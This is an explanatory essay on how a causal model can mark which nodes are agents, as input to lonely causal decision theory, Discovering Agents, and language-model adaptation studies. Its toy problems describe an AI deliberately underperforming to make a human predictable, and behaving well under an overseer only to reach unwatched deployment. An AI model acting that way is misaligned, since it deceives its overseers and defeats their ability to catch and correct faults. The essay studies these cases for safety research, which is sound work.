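# Identifying which parts of a causal model count as agents

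## Why a rule that ignores influence on agents needs to know which nodes are agents

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence involve a system that plans as though it could not affect what people, or other AI systems, decide to do. Such a system has no reason to lie to people or wear them down, because its plans assume that this won't change their choices. To plan this way, it needs a way to tell which parts of its world model are agents (roughly, things that choose what they do for the sake of the results). The answer is clear for a person or a door, but a realistic model will also contain thermostats, companies, trading programs and the system's own future self, and researchers disagree about how to classify these and on what basis.

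The most explicit rule of this kind is lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, 2021) defines it as an operation on causal graphs.

### Causal graphs and the three kinds of node

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) give the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. An arrow runs from a node for whether the sprinkler is on today to a node for whether the grass is green tomorrow. Each node also has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. The sprinkler runs on 30% of days. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler was on the day before, and has a 30% chance of being green if it was off.

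An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. Switching the sprinkler on by hand raises the chance of green grass to 100%. Painting the grass green doesn't affect the sprinkler, so someone who painted it should leave their estimate that the sprinkler was on at 30%, whereas someone who only observed green grass should raise it to about 59%. In the graph, fixing a variable from outside removes the arrows into it, because the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

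To add an agent to this graph, suppose that a Mr Jones owns the lawn and wants the grass to be green. He checks whether it is raining, then decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. The sprinkler becomes a *decision node*, a variable whose value an agent chooses. The grass becomes a *utility node*, a variable that the agent cares about for its own sake. All other variables, including rain, are *chance nodes*. The arrow from rain to sprinkler means that Mr Jones knows whether it is raining when he decides.

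*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version, called a causal influence diagram. The rules for chance and utility nodes are fixed in advance. A decision node has no rule until the agent chooses one, called its *policy*, and a perfectly rational agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Drawing a node as a decision therefore commits the modeller to a particular way of predicting it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) relates this to two "stances" described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A plain causal graph can represent the physical stance, which predicts a thing from its workings, while an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which predicts it from its aims.

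A graph can hold several agents. In a second version of the garden example, Hammond and colleagues have Mr Jones sometimes sow new grass. Birds like to eat the seed but cannot see it from a distance. They can see only whether the sprinkler is running, which is more likely when the grass is new. The birds' choice to visit is a second decision node, with an arrow into it from the sprinkler. Mr Jones therefore has a reason to leave a new lawn dry solely to keep the birds from guessing that there is seed. LCDT removes this kind of reason. If Mr Jones followed it, he would treat the birds' visits as beyond his influence and water the lawn if it needed water.

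### The rule, step by step

LCDT is a modification of causal decision theory, which judges each act by what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the point with two players who think exactly alike and each choose whether to cooperate. If one of them cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other will too, but it does not make the other cooperate, so a causal decision theorist gives it no weight. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with the moral that the theory is best understood in terms of interventions. In a causal graph that means setting the decision node to an action *a*, working out the probability of each outcome, and adding up the utilities weighted by those probabilities:

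EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | do(*a*)) × U(outcome)

An LCDT system does the same sum on a graph that it has first altered. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The system takes a causal graph of its situation in which every agent's decision carries a label that identifies it as one.
2. It traces each path of arrows from its own present decision to any other labelled decision, its own later decisions included, and deletes the last arrow on the path.
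3. Each decision that has lost an arrow now lacks an input. The system fills the gap with a fixed prior, meaning a probability for each of its own possible actions that does not change as it deliberates, and works out how the other agent would behave on average across those actions.
4. It computes the expected utility of each action in the altered graph and takes the best.

When a system considers sending an email, the rule cuts the last arrow in the causal chain, from the screen to the reader, rather than the first. The system can therefore still predict that the message will reach a server and appear on a screen, but its prediction of the reader's response stays at the prior. Other influences on the reader, such as the time of day, keep their arrows.

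The cut is also temporary. While learning, the system can keep an accurate model in which its actions influence people. It removes the arrows for that influence only when choosing an action. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger wrote that an LCDT agent should be well aware that those causal chains exist but should not care about them. On that reading, the rule is more a restriction on which routes to a goal may count towards the system's choice than a false belief about the world.

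### A door, a person and a button

This example uses invented numbers to show how the cut affects a choice. A system's goal is to get a door open. It can either ask the person standing next to the door to open it or press a button. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if not. The button works with probability 0.6, independently of what the person does.

Causal decision theory favours asking, which opens the door with probability 0.9, compared with 0.64 for pressing. After a press, the door stays shut only if the button fails and the person also does nothing, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

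Now suppose the person's node is labelled as an agent and the system follows LCDT, with a prior that gives each of its two actions a probability of 0.5. The system removes the arrow from its choice to the person and, for either action, uses the average probability that the person opens the door, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Asking is then worth 0.5, and pressing is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

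| | Ask the person | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| LCDT, 50:50 prior | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The system presses the button. The real chance that the door opens is still 0.64, so the system overrates this plan. It also rejects a better plan because that one works through a person.

Shimi and Hubinger give two conditions that must both hold before the prior can affect a choice: the system can influence some later node by a route with no agent on it, and an agent downstream of the system influences that same node. The door meets both conditions, since the button and the person each act on it. In this example, though, the system prefers pressing the button whatever prior probability it assigns to asking. As that probability rises from zero to one, the advantage of pressing shrinks from 0.54 to 0.06. The prior would change the choice if an open door were worth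 1 and pressing subtracted 0.3. The system would then press when its prior made asking the less likely action, and ask when its prior made asking the more likely one. In the second case, it would expect the person to open the door whatever it did, and would ask only because asking carried no penalty.

Shimi and Hubinger concede that it is unclear how to compute the prior, but say this makes no difference in the problems they study. Koen Holtman, who works on related designs, thought the gap was more significant in his comments on the post. The definition doesn't specify whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. Holtman suggested letting designers tune this to balance suppressing manipulation against keeping the system effective at its job.

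### Why give up so much

Shimi and Hubinger wanted to forbid deception, but they had no definition precise enough to do so, and they doubted that people could check a system cleverer than themselves for every trick. So they looked for a broader property that is easier to state and excludes deception along with much else. They accepted that such a system would not ask a person to open a door, though this seems a lot to give up.

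Their candidate was *myopia*, by which they meant doing the obvious best thing now without thinking too far about the consequences. Earlier work had tried to achieve this by limiting how far ahead a system looks. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by Hubinger and Mark Xu, considers an agent that gives no weight to future rewards and whose task is to imitate a human. Such an agent would never imitate badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. Shimi and Hubinger objected that nobody knows where to set a longer time limit, since one that is too short makes the system useless and one that is too long gives it room to deceive. LCDT lets the system plan years ahead, provided the plan does not work by influencing an agent. When a commenter complained that this hardly deserves the name myopia, Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

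A problem called iterated imitation best shows the rule at work. An agent plays *n* rounds, and in each round it tries to match a human's choice between two actions. In the first *n* − 1 rounds, it knows what the human will do and earns 1 for a match. A match in the last round earns 2*n*. If the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the human copies the agent's final action, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the human picks at random in the last round.

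An honest imitator matches every time in the early rounds and half the time in the last, for an expected total of (*n* − 1) + *n* = 2*n* − 1. An agent that fails on purpose until the last round gets 2*n*. With ten rounds, the totals are 19 and 20. Causal decision theory recommends failing on purpose, because the early mistakes cause the human to become predictable. This is a simple model of a worrying pattern in which a system behaves a certain way under observation to shape how a person will treat it later.

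Under LCDT the advantage disappears. In each early round, the system deletes the arrows from its present answer to its own later answers and to the last human. It then calculates that its present answer can't change the final round, so it chooses to match, which earns it 1. By the same calculation, it has no influence on the human in the last round, so either action will do. Shimi and Hubinger also tried softer versions, which cut an arrow only after the influence has passed through a set number of other decisions. Allowing just one brought the deliberate failure back, because the early answers have arrows directly to the last human.

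In their other test, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches, or in deployment, where nobody does. In training, misbehaving earns 1 and ends the run, while behaving well earns nothing and lets the agent continue. In deployment, misbehaving earns 4. By their account, an agent using causal decision theory behaves well at least some of the time, in the hope of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and cares only about the case where misbehaving is directly rewarded, so it misbehaves every time. This is the intended result. Hubinger explained in the discussion that LCDT is meant to ensure that a system misbehaves in deployment exactly when it does in training, so that its developers can see the fault and correct it, rather than to make the system well-intentioned.

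LCDT still has drawbacks, and Shimi and Hubinger list several. Suppose that a system must choose between two answers and earns approval for the right one. If a program checks the answer, LCDT finds the right one as well as causal decision theory does. But if a human reads the answer and then approves or disapproves, the system sees both answers as equally good, because its choice can affect approval only through the human, and LCDT ignores that influence. Holtman concluded that in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, all behaviours look equally good to the system when a person gives the rewards. In reply, Shimi and Hubinger propose using such systems mainly to predict or imitate other agents, which does not require influencing them.

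Joe Collman, another commenter, raised a different objection. If a person is flying a kite and an LCDT system considers burning it, the system must assume that the person's later choices (move the kite left, move it right) stay as the prior had them, even though the kite would be gone. Holtman compared the predicted scene to a person miming, holding a rope with nothing on the end. Collman worried that the system's beliefs about the kite would depend on how somebody happened to draw the arrows in the causal model. Hubinger accepted the oddity because it arises only when the system makes a choice and doesn't affect its learning. But the system still acts on the odd prediction, and Collman was right to ask what it might do as a result.

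### The rule does not supply the labels

The example so far assumed that the person at the door was labelled as an agent. If that label is removed and nothing else changes, step 2 has no arrow to delete. The system then computes 0.9 for asking and 0.64 for pressing, so it asks. Shouting that the building was on fire would score as high as asking if it moved the person equally well.

The system also could not recover the label from the graph's arrows and probabilities. If the person were replaced with a voice-operated lock that opens nine times in ten when someone speaks to it and one time in ten by malfunction, the graph would have the same shape and the same numbers. An LCDT system should talk to the lock but leave the person alone, and only the label distinguishes the two cases. The same problem arises in the formal definitions. In Everitt and colleagues' setup, a decision node has no rule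 until the agent chooses a policy. Once the policy is in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, in which the decision has a rule like every other node. Someone who receives only this finished model has to find out in some other way which node was the decision.

Shimi and Hubinger supply the labels in their test problems themselves. They remark that humans and agents appear in their diagrams as the same red rectangles because each problem comes with an annotation that marks which nodes are agents' decisions. This is fine for a toy problem with a handful of nodes, but it is much less clear that diagrams people draw for other purposes would be adequate.

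In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an AI system recommends posts to a user and aims for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, the opinions affect the clicks, and the designers do not want the system to win clicks by making the user's opinions more extreme. In the diagram, the posts are the decision, the clicks are the utility, and the user's opinion is an ordinary chance node. This diagram works well for their paper's question, which is whether the system has an incentive to control the user's opinion, but it is useless as an input to LCDT. The only decision in it is the system's own, so LCDT deletes nothing and does not protect the user. To represent the user as an agent, a modeller would have to split the clicks into a labelled decision for the user's choice to click and a utility node for the reward the system gets from it. The system would then rate every post as equally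 good.

People who draw these diagrams routinely leave out agents, and an overseer with no node in the graph cannot be labelled as an agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three kinds of node to study whether training can make an AI honest. It notes that the developers who train and evaluate a system are also agents with their own decisions to make, but often remain an implicit part of the model.

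Holtman raised a further problem with machine-learned models in the discussion of LCDT. A single node may represent the state of a large part of the environment, including vases, conveyor belts and people, so it is unclear whether the node counts as an agent's decision. Splitting the node could separate out the people, but a person or procedure would have to know where to split it. Holtman still thought that imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

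Shimi and Hubinger wrote that LCDT depends on knowing which nodes are agents' decisions, and that "all its guarantees disappear if this condition is void." In their example, a model describes a human as a mechanism with no single part that is an agent, so LCDT gives the system no reason to avoid deceiving that human. Hubinger later argued that LCDT at least reduces the problem of specifying myopia to that of specifying agency. That is a fair description, but it leaves open how to determine which nodes are agents.

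## Testing whether a system adapts when its consequences change

The person at the door and the voice-operated lock look the same in an ordinary causal graph, but only the person would respond to a change in what opening the door leads to. If opening it now sets off a loud alarm, and the person knows this, they will probably stop opening it on request. The lock will still open nine times in ten, because its mechanism doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper also turns the definition into a procedure that uses experimental results to produce a graph with the decisions labelled, which LCDT needs as an input.

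### The firm and the rock

Kenton and colleagues use the examples of a firm and a rock to distinguish behaviour that occurs because of its outcome from behaviour that merely suits the outcome. A firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably set a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any engineered plug. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run past. Kenton and colleagues take the idea from Dennett, who describes agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm has a reason for its price only if it would have set a different price had the reason not applied.

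This definition is an attractive basis for agent labels because we can learn from the experiment who is making decisions and what they want, without knowing either beforehand. It also works for very simple choosers, such as an animal that can only go left or right, since even a simple policy can change.

This test suits LCDT in particular because it picks out the systems on which lies, threats and promises could work. These mostly work by changing what someone expects to follow from a choice, so they don't affect a system whose behaviour doesn't depend on its consequences. Once a system is labelled an agent, LCDT's cut also removes cruder kinds of influence, such as pestering a person until they give in.

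### A variable for each rule

To make the test exact, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism variable*, which represents how that variable depends on its direct causes. In their running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the end squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slides the opposite way. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese, with arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being on each side.

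Many methods in machine learning assume that rules like these are independent of one another. For example, the physical law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption because their decision rules depend on the rules that govern the consequences of their decisions. The two-layer graph shows this dependence as an arrow from one mechanism variable to another, such as from the ice to the mouse's decision rule. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed graphs of this kind in *Reasoning about causality in games* (2023) for games whose decisions and utilities are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues start without the labels and work out when experiments can recover them.

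An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Picking the mouse up once and putting it in the left square changes its position in that trial, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes the rule for position, and after enough trials the mouse can learn to allow for it. The test of agency uses changes to rules because a system can adapt only to changes it can learn about. For the same reason, the experimenter measures the mouse's decision rule over many trials, after the mouse has finished learning.

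An arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule is shorthand for learning, which runs forwards in time, although the arrow seems to run backwards from consequence to choice. Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payouts, to show how such arrows arise. In a graph of two rounds, the rule for payouts affects the payout in round one, which the program uses to set its decision rule for round two. If the modeller leaves the choice and payout of round one out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the payout rule to the later decision rule. Merging the two rounds then gives one payout rule with an arrow to one decision rule.

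### Finding the arrows

In the mouse's world, the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability *p* = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by arriving there and finding it (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping to the left and finding it there (0.25 × 0.1). Its total chance is 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The best choice changes with either number:

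| *p* (ends up where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The advantage of right over left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so moving only one of *p* and *q* across one half reverses the best choice, and moving both leaves it unchanged.

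Algorithm 1 uses such reversals to find the arrows, one pair of variables at a time. To test for an arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter changes *p* while holding every other variable fixed, and observes whether the rule changes. With *q* fixed at 0.9, lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so the arrow belongs in the graph. Changing *q* while *p* stays at 0.75 reveals an arrow from the cheese's rule in the same way.

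Testing under only one setting of the other variables can miss a response. If the ice sent the mouse each way half the time, both choices would be equally good wherever the cheese was, so the mouse would have no reason to react when someone moved the cheese. The algorithm therefore tries the possible settings until it finds one in which a response occurs. It does this for every ordered pair of variables across both layers, which is 30 pairs in the mouse example.

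### Separating goals from means

At this stage the ice and the cheese seem to play the same role, since the mouse's decision rule responds to both. But the mouse wants cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To distinguish these roles, the experimenter has to break links in the causal chain and let the mouse learn that they are broken.

Kenton and colleagues call this a *structural mechanism intervention*. It changes a variable's rule so that the variable's probabilities are the same whatever values its direct causes take. An experimenter could do this to the cheese by tossing a coin after each trial and feeding the mouse if the coin lands heads, whichever square the mouse had reached.

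An arrow from the rule for a variable *W* to the rule for a variable *V* is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

- *V*'s rule can still respond to *W*'s rule after the experimenter has cut *W* off from everything it directly affects.
- *V*'s rule does not respond to *W*'s rule after the experimenter has cut *V* off from everything it directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is terminal. The cheese has no downstream effects in the graph to cut, so the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse in a random end square regardless of its choice, the choice no longer affects its position, and both choices give the same chance of cheese. Moving the cheese then has no effect on the mouse's decision rule.

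The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The experimenter tests this by tossing a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse. The mouse then eats half the time wherever it lands, so it has no reason to adjust to how slippery the ice is.

Cutting *W* off from its effects prevents the experimenter from mistaking a means for a goal. Cutting *V* off from its effects excludes rules that change together for reasons other than their consequences. For example, a statistical model of a website's users may change because the users have changed.

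Algorithm 2 labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points to its rule, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its rule, and a chance variable otherwise. It correctly labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the mouse's position a chance variable. The algorithm then assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes two decisions in a row, each of which a human may override. Both decision rules respond to the same utility, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. It would do the same for two separate agents who shared a utility. If a graph has no arrows between rules, as with a row of falling dominoes, the algorithm finds no agents.

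### What the theorem proves

Kenton and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns systems that satisfy five assumptions. For any such system, the two algorithms together recover the true graph, with every decision and utility correctly labelled and assigned to the right agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Every agent makes at least one decision that affects something it values. Such links connect all of an agent's decisions and utilities, and they never connect two different agents.
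2. Every agent chooses optimally, given what the others do, in every situation and after every change to the rules.
3. An agent that finds several decision rules equally good picks between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, so no other variable's rule has a terminal edge pointing to it.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

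The proof shows what most of these are for. It starts with a real decision that has a path of arrows to something the agent values. The experimenter sets the rules along the path so that each variable copies the one before it. The agent then earns 1 by choosing 1 and 0 by choosing 0, so an optimal agent chooses 1. If the experimenter inverts the last rule on the path, the agent switches to 0, and the algorithm draws an arrow. Finally, the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects. All decision rules are now equally good, and an agent with a fixed order of preference has no reason to switch, so the arrow counts as terminal.

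For variables that are not decisions, the proof relies directly on assumption 4, so the theorem excludes false alarms only by assuming that nothing except an agent's decision adapts as a decision does. This is legitimate in a theorem about recovering a graph, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular adaptive thing deserves to be called an agent. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the later journal abstract, is more guarded than the original. It describes a way to discover "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

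LCDT needs only the decisions, so it could work with less than the whole graph. Kenton and colleagues give looser conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a particular decision, at the risk of false positives elsewhere. The graph must include something the agent values, or a step towards it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. The person at the door only has to dislike alarms to meet these conditions.

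### Where real systems depart from the assumptions

No real agent chooses optimally in every situation. A mouse that isn't hungry, or that is used to turning right, may ignore the cheese when it moves, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its choice has nothing to do with cheese. Similarly, someone who keeps a promise whatever the consequences would, like the rock, show no change in any experiment confined to that promise. Hammond and colleagues extend their graphs to decision-making principles other than the best response to other players. That could be a starting point for a test of imperfect choosers, but Theorem 1 does not cover them.

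A system may also fail to respond because it doesn't know that anything has changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and includes the condition that the system is aware of the change. In the mouse experiment, repeated trials are supposed to provide this awareness.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how much awareness of a change matters for language models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They took tasks that a strong model had solved and identified an assumption behind each solution, such as the model being able to write files to a certain folder. They then changed the environment to make that assumption false but kept the instructions and goal the same. All seven models did worse. On one of three sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to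 53.4%. The models recovered a substantial part of the loss when the researchers told them what had changed, without advising them how to respond.

An experimenter who changed the environment without telling the models would thus have underestimated how well they can adapt. But not knowing about the change doesn't explain all of their failures, because the weaker models often ran into evidence of it, repeated the approach that had just failed and gave up early.

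A response is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If a system changes its behaviour in the way a particular goal would require, there is a good case for labelling it an agent. If it does nothing, it may have no goals, or it may be unaware of the change, indifferent to it or slow to adapt. This is a problem for LCDT, because a modeller who treats the lack of a response as proof that a system is not an agent will leave some agents unlabelled.

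Assumption 5 is the least realistic when the system is a person. To run the full procedure on voters, for example, an experimenter would have to arrange for the candidate with the fewest votes to win and make sure the voters knew. Kenton and colleagues point out that experiments are easy to run in software simulations, and that modellers can also run them as thought experiments. An LCDT system could perhaps run them inside its own model of the world. The labels would then depend on how well that model predicted people's reactions to arrangements nobody has tried.

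Even in software, the procedure may take a long time. A commenter raised this under *Discovering Agents*, the AI Alignment Forum post by zac_kenton (2022) that introduced the paper. Kenton replied that the running time probably grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to check grows at that rate, but the number of settings to try for each pair can grow much faster. Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones if the procedure took too long. He had no results on this, but expected that a coarser graph would still show whether any agency was present, though not necessarily how many agents there were or which variables were their decisions.

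Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, instead saw its main value as clarifying concepts, and considered it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as a contribution to theory, but it is less help to someone building an LCDT system, who needs to label the agents in an actual model.

### An agent that the test misses

Assumption 1 excludes a situation that is common in human life. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, where the first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, and the first agent's own utility depends on what the second decides.

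A ticket inspector might want passengers to buy tickets and care about nothing else. Each day she decides whether to check a particular train, but by then every passenger has either bought a ticket or not. Her decision determines whether a passenger without a ticket is fined, but it can't affect whether that passenger bought one, so the graph has no path from her decision to anything she values. The two algorithms label the passenger's choice as a decision and the inspector's choice and goal as chance variables.

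Her policy affects her goal even though no single check does, because passengers buy tickets if they expect frequent checks. In the two-layer graph, this influence runs from her decision rule to the passenger's decision rule, then to the ticket, and finally to her goal. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-layer graph accurate in such cases and say that Algorithm 2 misreads it. They note that assumptions 2 and 3 rule out agents who plan using this kind of influence, and they leave open how to extend the method to cover such agents.

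Improving Algorithm 2 would probably not be enough. Algorithm 1 tests what the inspector's rule responds to by having the experimenter fix every other rule, including the passenger's. Checking can't deter a passenger whose rule is fixed, so an inspector who understood the set-up would have no reason to respond to anything. The experiment would remove the deterrent effect that explains her behaviour. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same kind of graph to compare agents that follow different decision theories. It may be a better starting point for agents who consider the effects of a policy as well as those of a single act.

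The test would identify the inspector as an agent if she also disliked the paperwork that each check creates, because her decision would then directly affect something she values. Many people who rely on deterrence or reputation have side interests like this. Without one, the test would not label her an agent, even though she is a human making a deliberate choice, and an LCDT system could plan to talk her into staying at home.

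### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

Whether some systems count as agents depends on how much time the experimenter allows for adaptation. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But the thermostat's designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

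Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process adapts. After training, the policy is usually frozen and can't respond if its actions begin to have different effects. They therefore count the policy as an agent when it is taken together with its training process, but generally not on its own. They admit that considering a system's history may seem inconvenient, but they think it's an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

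Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on *Agent Incentives*, commented under the forum post that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with such a division. Somebody must decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of identifying them.

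Everitt replied that the bandit example shows how to get a natural division in any repeated game. He added that evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes, so any agency in a reflex comes from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than just inheriting agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

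Repetition answers Carey's question for the mouse, which learns from one trial to the next. But someone still has to decide what counts as a round of the game, which could be a trial, a product's next version or a generation of animals. If a round is a product's next version, the voice-operated lock falls into the same category as the person, because its makers would have redesigned it if they had known about the alarm. A modeller who counted that redesign as adaptation by the lock would label the lock an agent, and an LCDT system could no longer plan to open the door by speaking to it. If a round is a generation, most working parts of an animal's body would pass the test.

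For LCDT, a sensible time limit might be the length of the system's own plan. The system could manipulate any adaptation that happens during the plan, but not adaptation that finished before it began, such as the original design of the lock. If the lock's makers might redesign it during the plan, the modeller can give the makers their own decision node and leave the lock unlabelled.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later forum post that Everitt also worked on, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the speed of adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's classification of agents into those that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, while a person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat. They propose measuring speed by changing rules over different timescales, and effectiveness by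 comparing an agent's performance with and without a change. They place language models at Dennett's highest level, learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

That placement is hard to reconcile with the conclusion about frozen policies. A language model can learn from the text in its context, including the results of its own earlier actions, even though its parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, which would seem to put it in the same category as the thermostat.

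The closest match to the mouse is an experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train the language model Llama 3.1 to play Frozen Lake, a grid-world game. Without further training, the model could adapt to new maps and to environments that changed as it played. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a method in which language models explore an unfamiliar environment to learn how it works. This exploration was critical in complex settings where the models' earlier training led them to make wrong predictions.

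*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from context with further training. A fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was given a series of 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. Letting the model read records of its earlier attempts and their results raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing its parameters. When the model was also trained on its attempts as it went along, the rate reached only 51.6%. But reading the records often led the model to skip inspecting the current task or checking its work.

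Mirtaheri and colleagues' model learned about environments whose rules stayed the same, whereas the definition of agency concerns what happens when the rules change. Singh and colleagues' altered tasks come closer to testing this. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed on it and a revised one worked, so a model that succeeds has very probably changed its approach. On the set of tasks where the average fell to 53.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still solved 74.5%, down from 97.0% on the originals. A full version of Kenton and colleagues' test would also need a control in which the experimenter makes the model's actions irrelevant to the outcome, informs the model, and checks that it stops responding to changes in the environment.

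Whether any of this counts as a change of policy depends on what a policy is, which was Carey's question. If the policy is the fixed function that the model's parameters compute, from everything in its context to its next action, it stays the same throughout a conversation, and the model would not be an agent. The policy could instead include the earlier part of the conversation, so that it is what the model is disposed to do next, given what it has seen. New evidence about the effects of the model's actions can then change its policy, and the model can pass the test.

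The bandit example is a reason for including the conversation. A bandit program's code is also fixed, and only its record of past payouts changes from round to round, yet Kenton and colleagues treat its decision rule as changing. The mouse, too, may learn in the same way throughout the experiment while its memories change. Anyone who wanted to exclude language models would have to explain why a record in a context window counts for less than one in a program or a brain. A language model that gets feedback on its actions during a task should therefore be eligible for an agent label, even though its parameters are frozen.

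The test also doesn't specify how much adaptation is enough. On another of Singh and colleagues' sets of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 93.2% to 71.7% when the tasks were altered, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 52.7% to 17.6%. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently adapt, but not reliably. If it had a 17.6% chance of solving each of five altered tasks, it would fail all five about 38% of the time. An experimenter who concluded from those failures that it couldn't adapt would fail to label it as an agent.

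## Testing whether a goal predicts what a system does

Kenton and colleagues' test requires experiments that change what a choice leads to. In everyday life, people attribute goals without such experiments, by watching what something does and guessing its next move from what it seems to want. Dennett built a theory of agency on this habit, and researchers have since turned it into two measurements that could be used to label agents. One gives the probability that a system is an agent, and the other measures how much assuming a goal helps an observer predict what the system does.

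### The intentional stance

Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, then predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. According to Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that people can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

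This makes agency a matter of prediction, but Dennett doesn't think observers invent the patterns they find. *The intentional stance*, a passage of his on a Lancaster University web page, compares an Earthling, who uses the intentional strategy of predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts the physical paths of everything involved. The Earthling's prediction comes true after so many twists in those paths that its success would seem miraculous to anyone without the intentional strategy.

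The stance is worth taking only if it adds something to a mechanical description. A thermostat's mechanism explains why it closed its switch just as well as saying that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many inputs. A physiologist's account would probably not show what these behaviours have in common, whereas the goal of getting food does.

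### Agent or device

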